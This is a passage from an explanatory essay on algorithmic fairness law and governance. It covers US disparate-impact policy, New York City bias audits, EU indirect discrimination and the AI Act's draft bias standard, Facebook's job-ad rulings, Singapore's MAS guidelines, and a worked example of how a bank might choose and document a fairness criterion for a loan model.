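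More statistics would not settle whether an employer owes anyone a justification for a gap it did not intend, and there is a serious argument on each side. The simplest way for an employer to satisfy the four-fifths rule is a quota, so the worry about race-based hiring has some force. On the other hand, a learning procedure has no intentions, and its developer may have none that a court could find. Nobody needed to intend the disparity in the health-care model that predicted cost instead of illness. Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, warned of "inherent biases" in AI hiring tools when she denounced the agency's decision to stop investigating disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

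### What remains in force

The opinion did not change Title VII. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* notes that workers can still sue over disparate impact. Judges do not have to accept the executive branch's reading of the statute. The EEOC is also trying to withdraw its disparate impact guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027.

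The government is also giving up some of its ability to measure gaps. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Companies can still analyse their own records, but an outside agency will find it harder to notice a problem that a company has not looked for.

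According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the new credit rule does not affect state law, and a lender that uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race still commits intentional discrimination. Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In 2025, New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules, and Massachusetts settled with a student lender, partly over AI models that could disadvantage black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* concludes that the legal risk for lenders has shifted to states and private lawsuits.

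The AI Act that Colorado passed in 2024 required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but it set no numerical limit. In 2025, the legislature postponed the act's effective date.

New York City has enforced a narrower law since July 2023. Employers that use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for sex, for race and for combinations of the two. Checking the combinations would reveal a disparity at the imaginary employer whose separate audits by sex and by race found none. Its selection rates of 30% and 70% give a ratio of 0.43. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite it in court.

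### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in DUO's checks on student grants.

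European law has no four-fifths rule. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that a programmer could not fill this gap just by picking a number. European courts decide in each case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage has to be, what evidence can prove it and whether the aim justifies it. Their answers have not been consistent enough for a developer to turn into code. Wachter and colleagues value this flexibility because it lets courts consider circumstances that the rule's writers did not foresee.

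They do want courts to have better statistics, and they propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. The first step is to compare a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people approved. In the loan example, group 2 makes up 770 of the 1,410 people refused (54.6%) and 230 of the 590 people approved (39.0%), a disparity of 15.6 percentage points.

The court can then ask how much of this disparity remains among people who are alike in some relevant way. For a factor that divides n applicants into bands, the measure is

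CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵢ × DDᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of people in band i and DDᵢ is the disparity within it. Suppose the bank's applicants fall into two income bands.

| | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Disparity within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 300 of 600 | 150 of 300 | 0 points |
| Lower income | 60 of 400 | 80 of 700 | 7.4 points |

The average, weighted by the number of people in each band, is 4.1 points. Income accounts for most of the original gap of 15.6.

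Someone still has to decide whether income is an acceptable explanation. A judge might accept it for a loan but reject it if the lower incomes result from discrimination by employers. If the bank instead compared only people with the same score, it would find no disparity, because it makes the same decision for everyone with a given score. The measure gives different courts a common starting point, and a bank can calculate it without knowing who would have repaid. Like demographic parity, it does not show whether the bank's refusals were correct.

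A court usually examines a system after it has affected people, but an organisation such as a bank has to choose its model beforehand. If the permissible gap depends on how a judge later views the circumstances, the bank can prepare good evidence but cannot be sure that it complies. National legislators have not always helped. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) criticise Germany's draft reform of its equality law for leaving out algorithmic discrimination.

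### Facebook's job advertisements

Two public bodies made such a judgement in 2025 about how Facebook's algorithm chooses who sees job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had found that in France the algorithm showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women only 6% of the time, although the advertisements did not target either sex. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*).

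Facebook's owner, Meta, told the French regulator that the algorithm tries to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. It compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening magazine.

That defence appeals to accurate prediction. If women click more often on advertisements for preschool teaching jobs, a model that predicts clicks will show them more of these advertisements, and its predictions may be perfectly calibrated. But someone who never sees a job advertisement is less likely to apply, whereas a gardener who misses a sports brand's advertisement suffers little harm. The clicks also partly reflect which jobs men and women have held in the past, so a model that relies on them can help to keep men and women in separate jobs.

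The two regulators decided that relevance to users did not excuse the result. Meta rejected the French ruling, and neither decision has the force of a court judgment. The finding that 6% is unacceptable leaves open what share would be acceptable. The target for a mechanic's advertisement could be an audience that is half women, or one that matches the share of women among Facebook's users or among qualified mechanics. These targets would lead to very different algorithms.

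### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before a system causes harm. It classifies many systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. Their providers, the companies that develop them, were due to comply from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed the date to 2 December 2027.

Article 10 requires providers to examine the data they use to train and test a high-risk system for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, which eases the problem of missing data on group membership. The article does not specify a fairness criterion or a permissible gap between groups.

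Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The first AI Act standard, on quality management, was cited there in October 2026. A standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC, which are developing it, say in *European standards supporting the AI Act* that it covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and reducing bias. The German standards body DIN says in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it deals with bias from design choices as well as from data, and includes bias that is unwanted according to the provider's and user's own specification of the system.

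The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano reports that it acknowledges that a system cannot do best on every fairness measure at once. Providers would have to

- identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights,
- choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice, and
- fix the tolerances before testing.

They would record all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation.

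The tests would also require the provider to show that the system is acceptable. Suppose a provider sets a tolerance of 5 percentage points and tests a hiring tool on 200 people in each of two groups. The tool selects 30% of one group and 27% of the other, with a margin of error of about 9 points on the difference. A conventional test finds no significant difference, so the provider might call the tool fair. But the true gap could be as large as 12 points, so the provider has not shown that it is within the tolerance. With 5,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the margin would be about 2 points. A conventional test would then find a significant difference, but the tool would pass the tolerance test because the true gap is very probably below 5 points. Providers would therefore have a reason to test more people, whereas under a conventional test they can benefit from testing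 few.

Even when the tolerance is fixed beforehand, a provider's choice of measure can affect whether its model passes. A provider selling the loan model could choose equal opportunity, on the grounds that creditworthy applicants deserve equal treatment, and the model would pass with no gap. Under demographic parity, the same model would have a gap of 13 points. Developers usually learn how a model behaves long before its formal test, so they may know which measure it will pass.

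The draft requires testing the data and the system's output but only recommends checking real-world outcomes. A provider could therefore test a screening tool thoroughly without learning whom employers hired with it.

### Should providers make these choices?

Napolitano objects that the people affected would not see the bias profiles. Providers would share them with the authorities, but a rejected job applicant would have no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or what gap it considered acceptable. Most providers of high-risk systems would also assess their own compliance, without an outside audit. Discovering bias would still depend on someone taking the initiative, as Global Witness did with Facebook. Similarly, a case against the German credit agency SCHUFA reached the EU's highest court because a person who had been denied credit challenged the decision.

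A similar complaint before the European Ombudsman concerns the range of experts on the committee that writes the AI Act standards. The complainant had asked the European Commission for documents on the experts' affiliations and argued that standard-setting should be transparent and respect people's right to participate.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice of measure to providers. One standard has to cover hiring tools, credit scores and exam marking, and a measure that suits one can do harm in another. A provider knows what its system predicts, which data exist and which mistakes are likely. If the standard required a single measure, providers would have to meet it even where it harmed one group and helped nobody, as in the clinic example.

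That case is weaker where the choice depends on interests rather than expertise. A provider can explain better than anyone why its model misses some creditworthy applicants, but it has no special authority to decide how many of them the bank may turn away, and it has a commercial reason to prefer a lenient limit. It may also know little about the organisation that will use the system, such as how many places that organisation can offer or what happens to the people it rejects.

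Providers could keep the flexibility to choose different measures and still publish their choices, reasons and tolerances. New York City already makes employers publish selection rates without making them disclose the model, which weakens any objection that publication would reveal trade secrets. Publication would also help people bring claims of indirect discrimination under the older law, which they can do even when a provider is presumed to comply with the AI Act. A court could accept that a bank's supplier had fully followed the standard and still find that the bank's refusals were unjustified.

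## Who in an organisation should decide, and how

Where the law lets a company or agency choose its own fairness criterion, the data scientists who build the model often make the choice, because they are the first to notice that there is one. Many researchers and regulators want managers, lawyers, front-line staff and the people affected to take part as well, under agreed rules about who decides, who checks and who answers for the result. Such rules make up an organisation's fairness governance.

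### The case for deciding as an organisation

The choice of fairness rule can greatly affect an organisation's profits. In the loan example, when a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, the bank's result ranged from a profit of 160 to a loss of 180, depending on the rule. Few banks would let an analyst give up 100 of a possible 160 in profit without asking anyone, and setting a threshold can be a decision of that size. This is a sound argument for having directors decide what happens to the bank's own money. It is a weaker argument for having them decide what burdens fall on applicants, because a director has no more right than an analyst to speak for the people the bank turns away.

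Many remedies also lie outside the model, as Green and Narayanan both stress. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts reached a similar view in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she found that fairness methods can measure how many more men than women a hiring tool selects, but can't determine whether the difference is justified or how it affects the women who lose out. She suggests that an agency worried about fraud might do better to prevent it than to pay for a good detection model.

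The loan example shows how much an outside remedy can matter. Suppose the bank lends to everyone who scores 90% and has an employee review the bank statements of everyone who scores 60%. The employee approves two thirds of those who would repay and a tenth of those who would default. Each review costs 0.1, a tenth of what a repaid loan earns.

| Option | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 | Creditworthy people approved, groups 1 and 2 | Profit |
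|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend only at 90% | 280 | 40 | 63% and 18% | 160 |
| Equal opportunity, by refusing more of group 1 | 80 | 40 | 18% and 18% | 60 |
| Equal opportunity, by approving more of group 2 | 280 | 190 | 63% and 63% | 10 |
| Lend at 90% and review everyone at 60% | 315 | 124 | 71% and 56% | 197 |

The review shrinks the gap from 45 points to 15 and raises profit, because it adds information that the model lacks. Real reviewers might do worse, so the bank would have to test this. A data scientist who can only adjust thresholds cannot offer this option, because it needs staff and a budget. Managers also need the data scientist's scores to know which applicants are worth reviewing.

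Some disparities appear only when a person passes through several systems. Suppose an advertising tool shows a loan offer to 60% of group 1 and 51% of group 2, and everyone who sees it applies. A fraud check clears 90% of group 1's applicants and 76.5% of group 2's, and a credit model approves 40% and 34% of those who remain. At each stage, group 2's rate is 85% of group 1's, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. By the end, 21.6% of group 1 have a loan but only 13.3% of group 2, a ratio of 61%.

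*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), which describes one team's approach at Facebook, warns that earlier fairness fixes can together cause new harm. For example, if a bank's advertising and credit teams each correct for the same gap without telling each other, the bank overcorrects. To avoid this, someone needs to know what every system is doing, and that person could be a senior engineer as easily as a board member.

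Finally, someone must answer for the result. A rejected applicant needs to reach a person who can explain the decision and change it. That is rarely the person who trained the model, who may work for a supplier. A British review of algorithmic bias concluded that public bodies remain ultimately accountable for their decisions even when an outside company is involved, according to Global Government Forum's *UK review urges mandatory transparency on use of algorithms in public sector*. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that Singapore's financial regulator takes the same position. The need for accountability is a good reason to give the decision to someone with authority rather than to a large group, in which each member can blame the others.

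### What organisations do now

Many teams have no such arrangement. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who work on AI, with projects in 23 countries. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four put it first. Twelve reported little or no evaluation of fairness, and eleven relied on ordinary measures such as accuracy, which can hide large gaps between groups. Ten said their organisations kept no official record of fairness requirements, and only four said managers or other leaders helped to interpret those requirements.

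Better tools might not change this. One data science manager in the study measured demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration, and used software to plot fairness against accuracy. But the manager said fairness would lose priority unless someone made it an explicit product requirement.

The numbers are weak evidence of how common these habits are. Boufaied and colleagues did not systematically record the size of the organisations, and nearly half the participants had research jobs. Some worked on wireless communication or remote sensing, where there may be no groups of people to compare, so leaving out fairness might do no harm.

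American lenders are at the other extreme, because for about 50 years the law has forbidden them to discriminate, and government examiners regularly inspect them. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how lenders test their models. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending unit. Many described first rating each model's risk, which is higher the more directly the model affects customers. The riskiest models, such as those that decide who gets a loan or at what price, get the fullest tests. If a model shows a disparity, many lenders search for a less discriminatory alternative.

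The fair-lending unit usually only advises. Business managers decide whether to adopt a fairer model, and an executive may reject one as not worth the cost and accept the legal risk. Managers also decide, usually case by case, how much performance they will give up for a fairer model. Some companies accept no loss. Two interviewees thought this inconsistent. One pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet treat a similar loss as unacceptable when accepting it would narrow a gap between groups.

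These lenders have already taken the decision away from their data scientists, but this has not always made their models fairer. A manager with a profit target may care less about a disparity than the analyst who found it. Who decides therefore matters less than what that person must consider and who can challenge the decision.

Large technology companies had earlier tried to divide the work. Bakalar and colleagues describe three levels. Product questions concern whose interests a product should serve, policy questions concern the rules that express the organisation's values, and implementation questions concern whether models and human reviewers apply those rules equally well to everyone. They place value judgements at the first two levels and leave engineers to measure the third. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates equal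 treatment by the AI from a wider strategy for making products equitable.

Both divisions tell engineers what is expected of them and let them refer a problem elsewhere when measurement cannot solve it. But both papers are companies' accounts of their own methods, not independent assessments. Having a framework also did not prevent the 2025 rulings against Facebook over its job advertisements.

Even a company that wants to check its algorithms for fairness may lack the data. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its American members, who volunteered it in a survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026). The company considered that sample too small and too self-selected for general measurements. American lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. The choice between asking customers for their ethnicity, estimating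 it and going without involves privacy and trust as well as statistics, so an analyst should not have to make it alone.

### What two frameworks ask of leaders

The British advice comes from CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Slides about the review by CDEI (2021) list five things that leaders and boards should do:

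- understand what algorithmic tools can and cannot do,
- consider whether the whole decision process, including the tool, will treat individuals fairly,
- decide deliberately how much humans should be involved,
- set up ways to gather data and monitor outcomes for fairness, and
- understand their legal obligations and carry out impact assessments.

Burges Salmon's *CDEI review into bias and accountability in algorithmic decision making* quotes the review as saying that an assessment must also ask whether an algorithm is appropriate in the first place. An independent adviser to the review wrote in IFOW's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020) that the review did not go far enough. The government had asked about "bias", which people associate mainly with individual prejudice, but the adviser wanted to stop algorithms from amplifying historic inequalities. A company could follow all five points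 and still decide that such inequalities are not its concern.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's financial sector, has gone further by issuing guidelines that its supervisors will apply. It had published 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. The new guidelines, issued in October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS mainly expects institutions to assign clear accountability for AI risks, control those risks throughout a system's life, manage AI bought from others, and keep their efforts in proportion to the risk.

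The November 2025 draft proposed that boards and senior managers oversee AI risks and that institutions keep an inventory of their AI. The proposed controls included fairness, human oversight and testing, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines' parts on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and the controls throughout a system's life apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

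Neither framework supplies a fairness criterion. A bank could meet Singapore's main expectations with demographic parity, equal opportunity or a single threshold, as long as it knows who chose the criterion and manages the risks.

### A working procedure

An organisation could turn this advice into ten steps, adding some lessons from American lenders and from Amsterdam.

1. List every system that affects people, and rank the list by how much harm a mistake could do. A model that sets loan prices needs a full assessment, while one that picks the layout of a web page may need none. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reports that the draft guidelines called for an inventory of this kind.
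2. Name one owner for each system, a manager with the power to change it or withdraw it. A supplier cannot be the owner.
3. State what the system is for and whom it could harm. This is the time to ask whether the organisation needs an algorithm at all, before it has spent money on one.
4. Have analysts present several options that would work, including at least one that changes something other than the model. They should report how many people gain and lose under each, since a single figure for the gap between groups can hide a rule that merely refuses more people.
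5. Consult the people affected while the choice is still open, and ask them which options are missing as well as which they prefer.
6. Record the criterion, the groups to compare and the tolerance before the final test, so that nobody can pick a standard the system already meets.
7. Have someone more senior than the owner approve the choice, or the board if the stakes are high. The record should include the reasons and any disagreement.
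8. Monitor the final decisions and their consequences, not only the model's scores.
9. Give people a way to complain to someone who can overturn the decision, and look for patterns in the complaints.
10. Decide in advance what result would stop the system and what would replace it. The replacement should meet the same standard, which Amsterdam did not require of its caseworkers after Smart Check.

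The fourth step needs more than one kind of expertise. The Dutch human rights institute recommends a team with at least a lawyer, an expert in the field and a data scientist. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the humanities and social sciences. The engineers mostly defined fairness by how a system distributes its results, while writers in the humanities and social sciences paid more attention to history and power. A team of engineers could therefore measure an option thoroughly without asking why one group's records look worse.

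In the sixth step, a lender can start from a figure it already uses. If it retrains a model only after performance has fallen by 2.5%, it should have to explain why it would refuse a fairer model that performs 1% worse. Some of the American lenders accept a 1% or 2% loss in performance. One of them has searched through thousands of candidate models within a fixed budget.

Data scientists can automate part of the eighth step. *A Human-centric Approach to Fairness in AI*, by a data scientist who entered a challenge run by the Singapore regulator, suggests building the agreed fairness checks into the routine tests that software must pass, so that they run whenever someone changes the model. It also suggests that an internal review board judge the benefits and harms against the organisation's stated values, instead of adding them up in a formula.

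Organisations can usefully monitor more than gaps between groups. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, studied Kiva, a non-profit that arranges small loans for underserved communities around the world. The concerns people raised about its recommendation system went beyond these gaps, and the researchers identified a set of measures that staff can use to track those concerns and start discussions about how to set up the system.

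### The loan example on one page

The sheet below records an imaginary decision by the bank, using the figures from the four options above.

| Entry | What the bank records |
|---|---|
| System and stakes | Scoring model for personal loans, 2,000 applications. High stakes, because a refusal or an unaffordable debt can do lasting harm. |
| Owner | The head of personal lending, by name. |
| Purpose | To lend to people who will repay, and to find creditworthy people whom the scores miss. |
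| Possible harms | Refusing people who would repay; lending to people who cannot. |
| People consulted | Refused applicants from both groups, branch staff and debt advisers. Applicants asked for a second look at their papers. Advisers warned against lending more to people likely to default. |
| Choice | Lend at 90% and review everyone at 60%, with the same rule for both groups. |
| Options rejected | Refusing more of group 1 helps nobody. Approving more of group 2 without a review adds 60 loans that would end in default. |
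| Criterion and tolerance | Equal opportunity. The share of creditworthy people approved may differ by up to 20 points in the first year. The bank expects a gap of 15. |
| What remains unequal | The bank still refuses 116 creditworthy people in group 1 and 88 in group 2. It approves 32% of group 1 and 12% of group 2. |
| Measurement | Repayment by group, and the reviewers' approval rates by group. The scores give an estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid. Loans to a random sample of them test the estimate. |
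| Complaints | A second reviewer re-examines any refusal on request. The owner receives a summary every three months. |
| Stopping rule | The bank suspends the reviews if more than 15% of the loans they lead to end in default, or if the gap exceeds 20 points. It then lends only at 90% while the board reconsiders the options within three months. |
| Approval | The board, with the date, its reasons and any dissent. |

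The 15% limit on defaults is based on the cost of the reviews. The reviews lead to about 119 loans, and the bank expects about 11 of them to default. If about 18 defaulted, the loans would no longer earn enough to pay for the reviews.

No such calculation supports the 20-point tolerance. A critic could fairly say that the bank set the limit to suit the option it wanted, since it estimated the gap first. The sheet at least shows both the gap and the limit, as well as what a stricter standard would involve. Compared with the reviews, closing the gap by approving more of group 2 would give loans to 14 more creditworthy people in group 2 but 32 fewer in group 1. Group 2 would also have 52 more defaults, and profit would fall by 187. A board that cares most about equality could still choose that option, but it would have to defend those figures.

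The entry on measurement is the weakest, because a small random sample of refused applicants could take years to produce a precise estimate. The bank might therefore exceed its tolerance without knowing. The fallback is awkward too, because lending only at 90% brings back the 45-point gap. The board would have to judge whether that is better than continuing with poor reviews.

### Objections to deciding by committee

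Committees may know too little about the systems they govern. Some lenders share information poorly between teams. Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build the models, for fear of breaking the law on intentional discrimination, and at some, the builders cannot see the fairness test results either. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the modellers "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. Another left a job partly because the fair-lending staff would hardly talk to the business side.

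This problem comes mostly from how those lenders divided the work. Some have begun to let one team build the best model it can, freeze that version, and only then test for disparities. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that reports bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it so that they cannot work out the hidden data from the results. A board can also set the criterion and tolerance and leave every change within those limits to the team. It would then meet only to discuss the few high-stakes systems.

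Box-ticking is harder to prevent. When a lender wants to use a model that shows a disparity, its staff often write a memo for the regulator that lists the tests, any fairer alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Interviewees described much of this work as a defence of decisions already made, though such a memo could record an honest search. One said that many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search, which is different from wanting to find a better model. One lender often did not test ordinary credit models at all, because it was confident it could justify them as common practice.

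A decision sheet could also be filled in mechanically. This is harder to do if the sheet contains predictions that can turn out wrong, such as an expected gap of 15 points, and someone compares them with the results a year later. Publishing the sheet would also help, because outsiders could notice a tolerance wider than everyone else's. A company could still write whatever it needs to, especially if nobody outside reads the sheet.

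Collective decisions can also leave nobody responsible. Naming an owner partly solves this, but only if the owner has real power. Otherwise the organisation has just chosen whom to blame. One merit of the lenders' practice is that an executive who rejects a fairer model does so knowingly.

The most serious difficulty is that the organisation has a stake in the decision it is making. The bank bears any lost profit, while refused applicants bear most of the harm of a wrong refusal. Inviting applicants to a meeting does not give them a vote. In the loan example, the board's decision is easy because the reviews happen to raise profit. If the reviews had cost 100, the board might have followed the same procedure in full and still chosen the rule that earns 160 and approves 40 people in group 2.

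### What to leave to technical staff, and what to outsiders

Much of the work should stay with data scientists. They can correct faulty labels, check calibration, look for missing information and search for equally accurate models with smaller gaps between groups, without giving up anything the organisation values. Requiring a committee to approve each of these steps would delay improvements that hardly anyone opposes. Technical staff are also the most likely to see that a proposed fairness criterion would do harm, for example because a clinic could meet it only by treating some patients at random. They should be able to take that objection directly to whoever approves the criterion.

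There is a case for letting data scientists decide more themselves. For example, they could apply a single threshold without asking for a ruling each time, which is a reasonable default when the scores are good and the stakes are similar. A small company may also have no board with time for such questions. But someone still has to judge whether the conditions for the default hold. That includes judging what a refusal means to the people refused, which the scores don't measure.

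The conflict of interest is a reason to give some decisions to outside bodies. The Danish Data Ethics Council says in *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (Dataetisk Råd, 2026) that authorities and companies must understand which forms of bias they are choosing when they start to use an algorithm. Its chairman adds that the important question is which forms society is willing to live with. A bank has no standing to decide that for society, though it can answer for its own choices.

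The interviews about lending support a role for outsiders. Participants said regulators' inspections shaped their work more than the threat of lawsuits did, partly because inspections happen regularly whether or not anyone has complained. One lawyer at a lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". A participant who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there and doubted that insurers would start unless required to.

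Outside bodies have weaknesses too. Lenders mostly tested for disparities by race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Regulators also gave little guidance on how large a disparity or loss of performance was acceptable, so companies still set their own limits. Regulators' inspections are confidential, which makes them hard for the public to judge. A new government can also change a regulator's priorities quickly. The American consumer finance regulator, for example, in effect stopped looking for disparate impact when it issued a memo, well before it changed its rules.

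Approval by an outside body may not settle the matter either. In 2022, Denmark's Equal Treatment Board considered a tool that predicted which newly unemployed people were at risk of long-term unemployment. The tool took into account whether a person was of "non-Western origin". The board did not find it unlawfully discriminatory. The Data Ethics Council cites the case to show that a lawful system is not necessarily ethically defensible, so an employment agency would still have had to decide whether to use that information.

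A sensible division of responsibility would let outside bodies set minimum requirements, such as publication, regular inspection and a right of appeal. The organisation would choose a fairness criterion within those limits, and its technical staff would implement it and report when it fails.

### Whether governance improves outcomes

The evidence that governance makes decisions fairer is thin. Boufaied et al. and Black et al. report what people say they do, and neither study measured whether gaps between groups shrank. Lenders covered by the law have teams and tests that are often missing elsewhere, which suggests that supervision makes companies work harder on fairness, but this doesn't show how many more creditworthy people got loans. The interviewees may also have described their employers too favourably, and the researchers interviewed nobody at the smaller lenders.

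Evidence from individual cases is mixed. Outside scrutiny helped improve the hospital model that predicted cost, but that case does not show the value of a committee. Upstart also had an outside monitor but declined to adopt the monitor's approach. In Amsterdam, a pilot exposed the model's failure and an alderman was willing to act on it, so governance may have prevented harm even though it did not produce a fair model.

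A stronger test would compare similar decisions with and without a given procedure. A bank with 20 loan products could introduce the decision sheet for ten of them, chosen at random, and compare the changes in approval, repayment and complaints by group after two years. Ten products on each side would reveal only large effects, but several banks could pool their results. Singapore's guidelines apply to every financial institution in the country, so they will not provide such a comparison by themselves. The regulator could still learn something by collecting the same figures before and after each part takes effect.

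The comparison should also include cost. Weerts thinks organisations should in some cases be able to use algorithms for tasks such as fraud detection if they do it properly, but she questions whether it is always worth the expense of building and maintaining a system and involving all the necessary experts. If proper oversight costs more than an algorithm saves, the organisation has a practical reason not to use the algorithm, whichever fairness criterion it prefers.
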